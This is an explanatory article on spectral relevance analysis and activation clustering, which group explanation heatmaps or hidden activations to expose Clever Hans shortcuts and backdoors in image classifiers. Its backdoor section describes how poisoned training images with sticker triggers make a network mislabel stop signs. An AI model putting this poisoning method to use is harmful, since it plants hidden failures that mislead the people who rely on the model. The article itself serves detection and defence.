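# Clustering explanation heatmaps and hidden activations to find the different strategies behind a classifier's predictions

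## What does it mean for two inputs to get the same label for different reasons?

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "horse", "car" or "boat" for a photograph. Most classifiers today learn from labelled examples, and nobody writes down the rules they learn. Two photographs can therefore get the same label for different reasons without anybody noticing. Methods for finding such cases across a whole dataset appeared in the late 2010s. They compare what the model computed to produce each label.

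The standard example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs long used as an image recognition benchmark. About a fifth of its horse photographs carry a source tag, a line of copyright text near the bottom. "Horse" is the right label for these photographs, but Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) found in *Analyzing Classifiers* that one classifier relied largely on the tag to choose that label. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. When they cut the tag out of such a photograph, the classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, its answer changed from "car" to "horse".

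Most horse photographs in the collection have no tag, so the classifier had to use something else to label them. It therefore had more than one prediction strategy for the same label. A prediction strategy is the features and computation a model uses to reach a label for a group of inputs.

### Why test accuracy does not reveal the difference

Developers usually judge a classifier by the share of right answers it gives on a test set, a batch of labelled examples kept out of training. Suppose the test set has 100 horse photographs, 20 of them with a tag. One classifier recognises the animal's outline in all 100. Another uses the outline in 80 and the tag in the other 20. Both score 100%. The second would drop to 80% without the tags, but the developers don't suspect the tags, so they don't test without them.

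This is roughly what happened with PASCAL VOC. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the tag appears in about a fifth of the horse images in both the training and test sets, so a classifier could improve its test score by relying on the tag. Bach and colleagues compared the tag-reading classifier with a deep neural network that relied on the animal itself. On a standard measure of accuracy for the horse class, the tag-reading classifier scored 80.45% and the neural network scored 81.60%. These scores alone gave no reason to think that either classifier was broken.

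*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a smaller example to show that the problem is general. A model can tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position (which is correlated with the type of object in this dataset). All three rules work on any test pictures that come from the same source as the training pictures. A simple neural network trained on the task learned position. A new test set with the sizes shuffled would expose a model that counts pixels, but somebody has to think of testing size first, and nobody could list every feature a model might use in a real dataset.

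The flaw also appears outside toy tasks and old benchmarks. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that test data often contain the same accidental correlations as the training data. One of their examples is a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital. The markers correlated with the disease because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

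A Clever Hans strategy is a prediction strategy that gives right answers on the available data by using a feature unrelated to the task. If that feature got into the dataset by accident, it is an artefact. Researchers named this kind of failure after Clever Hans, a horse whose owner exhibited him in Germany in the early twentieth century. Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, whose posture relaxed at the right number of taps, and that he nearly always failed when he could not see the person asking.

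### Layers and hidden activations

When a classifier's answers don't reveal its strategy, we have to look at the steps between input and answer to find it. In a neural network, these steps are simple arithmetic, repeated many times. An image enters as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and passes through a series of layers made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total, often one that keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one score per label, and the network picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights and biases so that the network's labels match those of the training examples as well as possible.

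The layers between a network's input and output are its hidden layers, and the numbers they compute for an input are called hidden activations. For example, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) uses a classifier that takes a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit. Its last hidden layer turns the picture into 512 activations, from which the output layer computes ten scores, one for each digit. The 512 activations form a vector, or a point in a 512-dimensional space. Pictures that the network processes similarly land close together in that space. Two pictures can also land far apart and still get the same label, because the output layer reduces 512 numbers to ten and many different vectors give the same digit the highest score.

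Once each input is a point, a computer can cluster the inputs by looking for groups of points. The best-known method, k-means, sorts the points into k groups, where the user chooses k. It starts from k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It returns k groups even when the data have no natural groups, so a person still has to judge whether the split is meaningful.

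### Heatmaps and layer-wise relevance propagation

A person cannot read activations, but a heatmap is easier to understand. It gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a score for how much it contributed to one prediction, and software can display these scores as colours over the picture.

For a linear model, which only multiplies inputs by weights and adds them up, such scores are easy to get. Each input contributes its value times its weight, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* points out by way of introduction. In a network with several layers a pixel acts along many paths at once, and some neurons drop out because their totals are negative. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed a way to extend the idea to such networks. Layer-wise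 relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the score at the output and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share, its "relevance", among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied. If zᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron i supplied to neuron j (its activation times the weight between them), then the relevance of neuron i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

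where the inner sum runs over everything that fed neuron j. Because each neuron hands on exactly what it received, the total stays the same from layer to layer. This is the conservation rule, and it means that the scores of all the pixels add up to the output: Σₚ Rₚ = f(x).

A tiny network makes this concrete. Let it have three inputs: one pixel from the horse, one from the tag and one from the sky. Three hidden neurons compute

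- A = 2 × horse + 1 × tag
- B = 3 × tag − 1 × sky
- C = 3 × horse − 2 × tag

with any negative result set to zero, and the score for "horse" is 2A + B + 3C. There are no biases.

In one photograph with a tag, the three pixels have the values 1, 2 and 1. Then A is 4, B is 5, and C would be −1, so it is set to 0. The score is 8 + 5 + 0 = 13. Going backwards from the score, the relevances of A and B are 8 and 5, the amounts they contributed. Within A, the horse pixel and the tag pixel contributed 2 each, so each gets 4 of the 8. Within B, the tag pixel contributed 6 and the sky pixel −1, so they get 6 and −1. The totals are 4 for the horse pixel, 10 for the tag pixel and −1 for the sky pixel, which again add up to 13. The sky pixel's negative relevance means that it counted against "horse".

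If the tag pixel is set to 0 and the rest of the input stays the same, A falls to 2, B falls to 0, and C, which the tag had suppressed, rises to 3. The score is again 4 + 0 + 9 = 13, but now all of it is attributed to the horse pixel.

| | Photograph with tag | Photograph without tag |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (horse, tag, sky) | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Hidden activations (A, B, C) | 4, 5, 0 | 2, 0, 3 |
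| Score for "horse" | 13 | 13 |
| Heatmap (horse, tag, sky) | 4, 10, −1 | 13, 0, 0 |

The output is identical in the two columns, while the activations and the heatmaps are plainly different.

Conservation alone does not make a heatmap true to the model; that depends mainly on the proportional rule. Giving each of the three pixels a third of 13 would also satisfy conservation, but it would explain nothing. When Bach and colleagues introduced LRP, they defined it by constraints that many formulas can meet, and they noted that a formula that meets them may still produce a meaningless map.

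In practice, biases absorb some of the relevance. When the amounts supplied to a neuron nearly cancel out, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the scores become extremely large. The usual fix is to add a constant, the stabiliser, to the denominator, but this absorbs some relevance too. The heatmaps that exposed the horse tag came from a version with a stabiliser. Bach and colleagues accepted that this version doesn't fully conserve relevance because its heatmaps did best in a direct test. They replaced image regions with noise, starting with the regions that the heatmap ranked highest, and measured how fast the classifier's score fell. The score should fall quickly if the heatmap has picked out what the classifier uses. Doing well on this test seems a better reason to trust a heatmap than exact conservation of relevance.

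### Backdoors

The copyright tag got into the horse photographs by accident, but an attacker can also plant a second reason for a label on purpose. This planted behaviour, called a backdoor, makes the model assign the attacker's chosen label (the target class) to inputs that contain a particular pattern (the trigger).

Gu and colleagues built the example that most later work repeats. They superimposed a sticker about the size of a Post-it note on photographs of American stop signs, labelled the results as speed-limit signs and added them to the training data. They tried a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as stickers. The resulting networks classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor, so a test on ordinary signs would have raised little suspicion.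 The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In that work, the attacker trains the network and delivers it to the victim, and so can change anything, down to the individual weights. The methods that search hidden activations for backdoors assume a weaker attacker. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) sets out the threat model, meaning what the attacker can and cannot do. The attacker can alter some fraction of the training examples, including their labels, but cannot control the training or change the finished model. Such an attacker could be a dishonest crowdworker who labels images, or someone who has compromised a website from which a company collects its data. The altered examples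 are called poisoned examples, and their share of the training data is the poisoning rate. The rate need not be large. In the handwriting experiments of Gu and colleagues, the attack worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set.

Against the weaker attacker, the defender trains the model and has the whole training set, including the poisoned examples. The defender can therefore run every example through the model and record its hidden activations, but doesn't know whether there is a trigger or what it would look like.

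Artefacts and triggers both give the model a second route to a label, but test accuracy misses them for different reasons. The copyright tag appears on photos of real horses in both the training and test sets, so the model gets right answers and a good score by relying on it. The sticker causes wrong answers, but only on signs that carry it, and the defender's test set has none. An attacker also chooses the trigger and the number of poisoned examples, perhaps knowing which inspection the defender will run, whereas nobody designed the copyright tag to survive an inspection.

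### The idea the methods share

Most of the images labeled "speed limit" in the poisoned training set show real speed-limit signs, and the rest show stop signs with stickers. The model gives both the same label, but according to Chen and colleagues it relies on features of speed-limit signs for the real ones and on features of a stop sign together with the trigger for the poisoned ones. They write, "This difference in mechanism should be evident in the network activations". Similarly, if the tag decides one horse prediction and the animal's outline decides another, the two heatmaps should be bright in different places.

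The method is to take the inputs that share a label, compute a heatmap or a vector of hidden activations for each, and look for a group that differs from the rest. If the inputs had different labels, the biggest differences would be between classes, such as horses and cars, and would hide the differences within each class.

Three methods take this approach. Spectral relevance analysis, by Lapuschkin and colleagues, clusters heatmaps. Activation clustering, by Chen and colleagues, compresses the hidden activations of each class to fewer dimensions, then runs k-means on them with k = 2. Spectral signatures also uses hidden activations but doesn't cluster them. It finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most and scores each example by how far it lies along that direction.

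The "should" in Chen and colleagues' sentence expresses an expectation, and whether a separate group really proves a separate mechanism is open to dispute. Gu and colleagues had found some early support for the expectation. When they averaged the activations in a late layer of one of their traffic-sign networks, three groups of neurons responded only to signs with the trigger, while the other neurons seemed unaffected by it. This separation is very clean, but it comes from a single network with a conspicuous sticker as the trigger. The tiny network above is perhaps more typical. There, the tagged photograph still got 4 of its 13 points from the horse. Two reasons for one label will often overlap like this, and the methods then have to separate inputs that differ only in how much each reason counts.

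## How does spectral relevance analysis group heatmaps into strategies?

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, groups similar heatmaps without needing a list of strategies to look for. Lapuschkin and colleagues compare the heatmaps of one class with each other, link those that are most alike, and use spectral clustering to find groups with many links inside them and few links between them. "Spectral" refers to the spectrum of a matrix, which is the list of its eigenvalues.

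### From heatmaps to a network of links

The analyst picks a class, such as "horse", and computes a heatmap of the "horse" score for every image with that label. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for each of the 20 classes in the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set.

Because the photographs and their heatmaps differ in size and shape, the next step is to shrink all the heatmaps to a common format. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a 20 by 20 grid over each heatmap and added up the scores in each cell (sum pooling). This reduces each heatmap to 400 numbers without changing its total relevance. They report that shrinking makes the later steps faster and the results more robust. The results are probably more robust because a feature that moves by a few pixels usually stays in the same cell. But two heatmaps that are bright on the same object in opposite corners of the picture still have almost nothing in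 common when compared cell by cell.

The computer then links each heatmap to its k nearest neighbours, the k heatmaps whose 400 numbers differ least from its own. (In k-means, k is instead the number of clusters.) Lapuschkin and colleagues set k = log n, where n is the number of heatmaps. With the natural logarithm, each heatmap in a class of 300 images would have about six neighbours. Some links hold in only one direction, because an unusual heatmap may not be among the nearest neighbours of any of its own neighbours. Lapuschkin and colleagues kept these links too.

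They took these settings from von Luxburg (2007), *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. The choice of log n rests on theorems about very large samples. If the points come from one unbroken region and k grows like log n, the links will eventually join all the points into one network. Von Luxburg suggests log n only as a first approximation for very large graphs, and warns that the theorems don't really help in choosing k for a finite sample. PASCAL VOC has fewer than 10,000 photographs for 20 classes, so its classes are not very large.

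### How eigenvalues count groups

The links go into a matrix W with one row and one column for each heatmap. The entry wᵢⱼ is 1 if heatmaps i and j have a link and 0 if they don't. The sum of row i is the degree of heatmap i, which here is just its number of links. A second matrix, D, has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The graph Laplacian is the difference between the two:

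L = D − W

To see why this matrix is useful, give every heatmap i some number fᵢ, and add up the squared differences across all the links:

fᵀLf = Σ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)², summed once over each pair

This total penalizes giving different numbers to linked heatmaps, and it is zero only if every two linked heatmaps have the same number. All the heatmaps in a connected group must then share one number, because chains of links join them. Groups with no link between them can have different numbers without increasing the total, so one number can be chosen freely for each group.

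An eigenvector f of L is a list of numbers, not all zero, that L multiplies by a single factor, the eigenvalue λ, so Lf = λf. If we scale f so that its squares add up to 1, its penalty, fᵀLf, is exactly λ. An eigenvalue of zero therefore means that f has no penalty. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected groups, as von Luxburg proves, because each group adds one value that can be chosen freely without a penalty. There is always at least one zero eigenvalue, because any set of heatmaps forms at least one group.

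Suppose we have six heatmaps of horse photographs. Numbers 1, 2 and 3 are bright on the animal, and numbers 4, 5 and 6 are bright on the copyright tag. The natural logarithm of 6 is about 1.8, so we take k = 2, and each heatmap gets links to the other two of its kind. The result is two separate triangles. Each triangle contributes this block to L:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 |
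| −1 | −1 | 2 |

Multiplying the block by (1, 1, 1) gives (0, 0, 0), so one eigenvalue is 0. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0) gives (3, −3, 0), and multiplying it by (1, 1, −2) gives (3, 3, −6), so the other two eigenvalues are both 3. The two triangles together have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, and the two zeros indicate that there are two groups.

Real heatmaps rarely separate so cleanly. Suppose heatmap 3 also has a little relevance on the tag, so we join it to heatmap 4 with a weak link of weight 0.1. All six heatmaps are now connected, so only one eigenvalue is exactly zero. The eigenvalues become about 0, 0.064, 3, 3, 3 and 3.14. The second is still small because a list that is positive on one triangle and negative on the other has a large difference only across the weak link. The jump from 0.064 to 3 is the eigengap. Two eigenvalues come before it, so the estimate is still two groups.

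Other ways of linking the six heatmaps show what the eigengap can and cannot pick up:

| Links among the six heatmaps | Eigenvalues of L |
|---|---|
| Two separate triangles | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Triangles joined by one link of weight 0.1 | 0, 0.064, 3, 3, 3, 3.14 |
| Triangles joined by one link of weight 1 | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 |
| Triangles joined by three links of weight 1, one for each heatmap | 0, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5 |
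| A link between every pair | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| A single chain from heatmap 1 to heatmap 6 | 0, 0.27, 1, 2, 3, 3.73 |

With one full link between the triangles, there is a clear gap after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two groups. With three links, the gap no longer indicates two groups, and with a link between every pair, the only gap comes after the first eigenvalue, which indicates one group. The chain has no distinct groups and its eigenvalues climb gradually, yet its second eigenvalue, 0.27, is lower than the 0.44 of the two triangles with one full link. A low second eigenvalue is therefore not enough to show that there are distinct groups, and the analyst also has to look at the eigenvalues that follow. This matters because Lapuschkin and colleagues also used the eigenvalues to decide which classes to examine. They plotted the five smallest for each class and sorted the classes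 by the second.

They also recreated a test by von Luxburg on artificial data, with points drawn from four bell curves centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the curves did not overlap, and four eigenvalues were exactly zero. At 0.4 the curves overlapped somewhat, but the gap after the fourth eigenvalue was still clear. At 0.8 the gap had disappeared, although the data still came from four curves. Finding no eigengap is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has only one strategy for a class, because several strategies may overlap too much to produce a gap.

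### Why the Laplacian needs normalising

The eigenvalues of L depend on how many links the heatmaps have. A triangle has nonzero eigenvalues of 3, while a group of 100 heatmaps with links between all of them has nonzero eigenvalues of 100. Since k grows with n, larger classes tend to have larger eigenvalues, and a comparison between classes would partly be a comparison of their sizes. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used the symmetric normalised Laplacian:

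L_sym = D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2)

The formula divides the entry of L for each pair of heatmaps by the square root of the product of their degrees. The triangle's eigenvalues of 3 become 1.5, and the large group's eigenvalues of 100 become about 1.01. All the eigenvalues of L_sym lie between 0 and 2, and the number of zeros still equals the number of disconnected groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues say they chose L_sym because it allows meaningful comparisons between sets of different sizes.

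Von Luxburg also recommends normalising, partly because the plain Laplacian can produce useless clusters of a single point, but prefers another normalised version, D⁻¹L, which Delzer and Bender use when they restate SpRAy. The two versions have the same eigenvalues, so the choice between them affects the eigenvectors but not the eigengap. With L_sym, heatmaps in the same group can get different eigenvector entries just because they have different degrees. The usual correction is to rescale each heatmap's entries before clustering.

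### From eigenvectors to clusters

The analyst estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues and uses the eigenvectors to work out which heatmaps belong to which group. In the standard procedure, the analyst takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, as many as there are groups, and writes them side by side as the columns of a matrix. Each row of the matrix then describes one heatmap.

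For the two triangles with the faint link, the first eigenvector of L gives every heatmap the same number, so it can't separate them. The second is roughly (1, 1, 0.94, −0.94, −1, −1). The animal heatmaps are close to 1, the tag heatmaps are close to −1, and the two heatmaps that share the faint link are slightly closer to 0. K-means can easily split these numbers into two clusters. Each heatmap now needs only two numbers instead of 400. According to von Luxburg, k-means is not essential here. If the groups are distinct, almost any clustering method will find them at this point.

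K-means could also run directly on the 400 numbers, which would be much simpler. Delzer and Bender note that Lapuschkin and colleagues gave no explicit reason for preferring spectral clustering. They suggest that it is well established and can handle large, complex datasets and clusters that are not convex. A set of points is convex if the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. K-means assigns each point to the nearest centre, so it always divides the space into convex regions and will cut a long curved group into pieces.

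Heatmaps could easily form such a group. Suppose a classifier always relies on the horse, which stands on the left, in the middle or on the right, depending on the photograph. The heatmaps from the far left and the far right have no bright cells in common. But with enough photographs of the horse in between, a chain of neighbouring heatmaps connects the two ends, and spectral clustering can keep them together. The eigengap may have been another reason to choose spectral clustering. Lapuschkin and colleagues use it to choose the number of clusters and to compare classes, and k-means on its own produces nothing comparable.

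### The t-SNE picture

Lapuschkin and colleagues also show their clusters in scatter plots, where each point is a heatmap. They made the plots with t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. T-SNE turns the distances between heatmaps into probabilities that one is a neighbour of another. It does the same for the points in the plot, then moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. Lapuschkin and colleagues list this step as optional and "not part of the analysis strictly speaking".

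A person can use the t-SNE plot to see which heatmaps lie together, pick a group that looks odd and open the photographs behind it. But the plot is not evidence that the clusters are real. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that data with barely separated clusters can produce a plot with perfectly separated ones. This happens because t-SNE gives the same result if we add the same constant to every squared distance. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between heatmaps in the same group and 9 between heatmaps in different groups. Adding 1,000 changes these values to 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances themselves differ by less than half a percent, but the plot stays the same.

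t-SNE can also hide real clusters. When Bergam and colleagues added a single point at the overall average of data with two high-dimensional clusters, the two clusters disappeared from the plot. They also found that t-SNE often places outliers inside the main groups, which makes unusual heatmaps harder to find.

Adding 1,000 to every squared distance doesn't change SpRAy's links either, because each heatmap keeps the same nearest neighbours. W and all the eigenvalues therefore stay the same. If links are simply present or absent, an eigengap shows that heatmaps in different groups are seldom nearest neighbours, but not how far apart the groups are. Measuring that separation requires the distances between the heatmaps. The silhouette score, for example, compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster.

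Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the distances for the t-SNE plot from the same matrix W they used for clustering, so a plot that agrees with the clusters is not independent evidence for them. Bergam and colleagues also cite a proof that the early phase of t-SNE is asymptotically equivalent to spectral clustering, so some agreement is expected anyway. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) later tied the two even more closely by running t-SNE on the rows of eigenvector values so that the plot would match the cluster labels.

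### What the analyst has to choose

The analyst first chooses a rule for computing heatmaps, and can also take relevance scores from a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different versions of LRP for their two image classifiers. For the deep neural network, they treated contributions for and against a label separately, with weights of 2 and −1. The classifier that relied on copyright tags first summarises small patches of the image, so they spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which makes the heatmaps coarser. If only one classifier's heatmaps form clear clusters, the different rules could be part of the reason.

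The size of the shrunken heatmaps seems to matter less. Lapuschkin and colleagues got the same qualitative results with grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 cells. The smallest grid keeps only 25 numbers per heatmap, so the clusters they found must differ in the broad location of the relevance, not in fine detail. Weighting links by distance, instead of giving every link a weight of 1, changed the eigenvalues only a little. They also report that small changes to t-SNE's two main settings had little effect on its results.

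These checks don't determine k, the number of neighbours. Von Luxburg warns that spectral clustering can be quite sensitive to how the analyst builds the graph, and knew of no systematic study of the effect. In the six-heatmap example, suppose each heatmap's third-nearest neighbour is a counterpart in the other triangle. With k = 2 the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, which clearly indicate two groups. With k = 3 they are 0, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, which no longer indicate two groups, although the heatmaps are the same. If k is too small, the network breaks into fragments, and spectral clustering returns the fragments as clusters.

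When the eigengap is unclear, someone also has to judge how many clusters to use. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) provides tools for running SpRAy, including an example program that runs k-means for every number of clusters from 2 to 19 and stores all the results. A person can then compare them in an interactive viewer, next to the original images and their heatmaps. A more recent implementation, Critical Data's *SpRAy (Heatmap Clustering)*, can choose the number automatically, but users still have to choose a heatmap method, a measure of similarity and a size. Its documentation advises against using SpRAy on very few samples, because spectral clustering then becomes unstable.

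Lapuschkin and colleagues call SpRAy "semi-automated", which is more accurate than their statement elsewhere that it summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". The computer returns unnamed groups of heatmaps, so a person has to look at the heatmaps and photographs in a group, work out what they have in common, and decide whether it is a legitimate reason to answer "horse". For example, if the heatmaps in a group are bright in one corner, a person has to notice that the photographs have a copyright tag there.

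In the original version, a person also had to read the eigenvalues of each class. That is manageable for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, but Anders and colleagues, in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, considered it infeasible for datasets with many classes. They automated this step with a score based on Fisher discriminant analysis, which is high if the clusters of a class lie far apart compared with the spread inside each cluster. They rank the classes by their average score over several clusterings, so that a person can start with the most suspicious ones. That person still has to open the clusters and interpret them.

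## What did clustering heatmaps reveal about trained image classifiers?

Lapuschkin and colleagues first tried SpRAy on horse photographs, to test whether clustering could recover a known Clever Hans strategy. Bach and colleagues had found the copyright tag in 2015 by looking at heatmaps, some years before anyone clustered them. The aeroplane photographs were a harder test, because there the clusters led to a flaw that nobody had noticed. All of this work, including the later analysis of the much larger ImageNet collection, concerns image classifiers designed in the early and middle 2010s, so it shows what the method can find but provides little evidence about which flaws today's models have.

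### Two classifiers with similar scores for horses

The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, a leading design before deep networks replaced it. It describes small patches of a greyscale picture by the edges in them, summarises how the patches differ from 256 typical patterns, and passes the summary to a linear model. It makes a separate summary for each of eight areas: the whole picture, three strips and four quarters. The linear model can therefore give a high weight to a pattern in one area, such as the lower left.

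The other classifier was a deep neural network that had learned to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and was then fine-tuned, or trained further, on PASCAL VOC photographs.

They compared the two by average precision. For "horse", this means ranking all the test photographs by their "horse" score and measuring how consistently those that show horses rank above the rest. A perfect ranking gets 100%.

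| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Average of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The neural network was clearly better overall. Someone looking for problems in the Fisher vector classifier would probably have started with classes like "sheep", where it did far worse than the network, rather than with "horse", which would have looked like one of its successes.

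### Four clusters of horse heatmaps

SpRAy divided the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps into four clusters. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on wooden hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping course. In the other two, it was on the tag, with one cluster for portrait photographs and one for landscape photographs. The tag probably produced two clusters because portrait and landscape heatmaps are scaled to the same 20 by 20 grid, which puts the tag in different cells.

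The eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and the fourth, which suggests three or four groups. The t-SNE plot fits this. The two tag clusters lay clearly apart from the other heatmaps, which formed one main cloud that the clustering split further. It is harder to tell whether each of the four clusters is a separate strategy.

The neural network's horse heatmaps had their largest eigenvalue gap after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single connected group. The heatmaps were bright on horses and riders, and no cluster formed around the tag.

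Ranking the 20 classes from lowest to highest second eigenvalue put "horse" first for the Fisher vector classifier and sixth for the neural network. An analyst following the Fisher vector ranking would have examined the horse heatmaps first, even without knowing about the tag. This is the best evidence in the horse study that SpRAy is useful in practice, since finding a cluster is much easier when the analyst already knows which class to examine.

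### Were the clusters only groups of similar photographs?

The tagged photographs all came from one horse-themed image collection on the web, so they might look alike. If so, clustering the photographs themselves would produce the same groups, and the heatmaps would add nothing.

To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the same analysis on the raw photographs. The largest gap again came after the first eigenvalue. The clusters contained photographs with similar layouts and colours, and the tag groups did not appear.

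A weakness of this control is that the researchers shrank the photographs to 20 by 20 as well, which must nearly erase the tag because it covers so few pixels. Sum pooling, by contrast, preserves a heatmap's relevance on the tag. The control therefore shows only that clustering small versions of the photographs would have missed the tag, not that every method of comparing photographs would.

The neural network is a better comparison because its heatmaps came from the same photographs, with the same tags, and went through the same clustering. They formed no tag cluster. Similarity between the photographs can't explain this difference between the two classifiers, though the classifiers did need different LRP rules.

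Lapuschkin and colleagues also measured each classifier's recall, the share of horse photographs it recognised, separately for photographs with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher for photographs with the tag, while the neural network's was nearly the same for both groups.

### Removing the tag and adding it elsewhere

A heatmap that is bright on the tag could be a wrong explanation of the model, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag and the Fisher vector classifier stopped detecting a horse, the relevance in the tag's corner also disappeared, while the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The same kind of edit changed neither the neural network's prediction nor its heatmap.

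Adding the tag to the sports car picture changed the classifier's prediction to "horse", even though the picture contains no horse. The green meadow appears in both versions, so it can't have caused the change. Removing the tag from the horse photograph showed that the prediction depended on the tag there, but it left open whether the prediction also depended on the horse.

These edits change individual pictures, while the recall figures extend the conclusion to the whole class. The recall figures are weaker evidence of cause because they compare different photographs. Together, the two results are strong evidence that the tag clusters correspond to something the classifier used.

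Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why only one of the classifiers learned to use the tag. The Fisher vector classifier has separate features for each area of the picture, which makes a mark in a fixed place easy to exploit. It also learned only from PASCAL VOC, which is small and not very varied. The neural network had already learned from many animal pictures in ImageNet, including zebras and sorrel horses, and only needed to adapt what it had learned. These reasons are plausible, but they weren't tested separately.

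### What the other classes showed

"Boat" came second in the Fisher vector ranking, with a noticeable jump in the second eigenvalue before the third class, "car". Its heatmaps formed one main group with one or two weakly connected subgroups. The Fisher vector classifier relied on water in the lower part of the image, and boats that hid the water or broke the line of the horizon often counted as evidence against "boat". It classified a photograph of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane", while the neural network still treated the wreck's outline as evidence for "boat".

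For most of the 20 classes, the eigenvalues indicated one connected group for both classifiers, but this doesn't show that the classifiers used sound features for those classes. The Fisher vector classifier also relied on empty background in the upper half of a picture to detect aeroplanes, which was visible in the t-SNE plot but much less apparent in the eigenvalues. SpRAy looks for differences within a class, so it may find no second group if a classifier uses the same bad feature for nearly every photograph. The tag was easier to detect this way because only about a fifth of the horse photographs had it.

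### The aeroplane borders

So far, the neural network seems to be the reliable classifier of the two. It scored higher, and its heatmaps were mostly bright on the objects themselves. The researchers had also inspected its heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and noticed nothing wrong with "aeroplane".

The SpRAy results for the network's aeroplane heatmaps prompted a second look because there were large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues, which was unusual for this network. One small cluster contained heatmaps that were bright along the top and bottom edges of the picture.

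The researchers had added those edges while preparing the photographs for the network, which accepts only square pictures. They scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side, filled the rest of the square by repeating the pixels at the photograph's border, and then cut out the central 227 by 227 pixels. If a photograph shows an aeroplane in a clear sky, this padding adds plain blue bands, and the network had learned to use them as evidence for "aeroplane". Nobody could have found this artefact by looking through the original dataset, because the original photographs had no padding.

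Here the raw photographs also formed groups, with aeroplanes in blue sky in one and aeroplanes on the ground in another. The cluster of border heatmaps could therefore have been a by-product of the sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the borders by making the photographs square in six ways:

- copying the border pixels, as before
- mirroring the picture at its edges
- cropping it to a square
- filling the space with sky blue
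- filling it with one random colour
- filling it with random noise

On the aeroplane photographs, every alternative to copying the border lowered the average "aeroplane" score. Noise lowered it most, followed by a single random colour and then sky blue. In two example photographs, though, sky blue raised the score slightly, and it could make the bright borders appear in the heatmap.

Noise might lower a classifier's scores whatever it had learned, so the lower scores alone would not be conclusive. The researchers therefore repeated the test on about 4,700 photographs from the other 19 classes. Adding bands of a suitable plain colour, such as blue, raised the "aeroplane" score of these photographs, while noise, mirroring and cropping tended to lower it. A general disturbance can't easily explain the increase. Bands at the top and bottom also had a larger effect than bands at the sides. This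 makes sense, because someone who photographs a flying aeroplane points the camera upwards, which keeps the ground and rooftops out of the frame.

The artefact was real, but the network apparently still relied mainly on the aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that the network didn't depend on the border to recognise one. They warn that it might report many false aeroplanes if someone pointed a camera at the sky. This is a reasonable guess from the padding tests, but they didn't measure it.

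Preparing medical images for a classifier can also introduce shortcuts. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to classifiers of brain scans and, according to its title, links a shortcut to the routine removal of the skull from the scan.

### From 20 classes to 1,000

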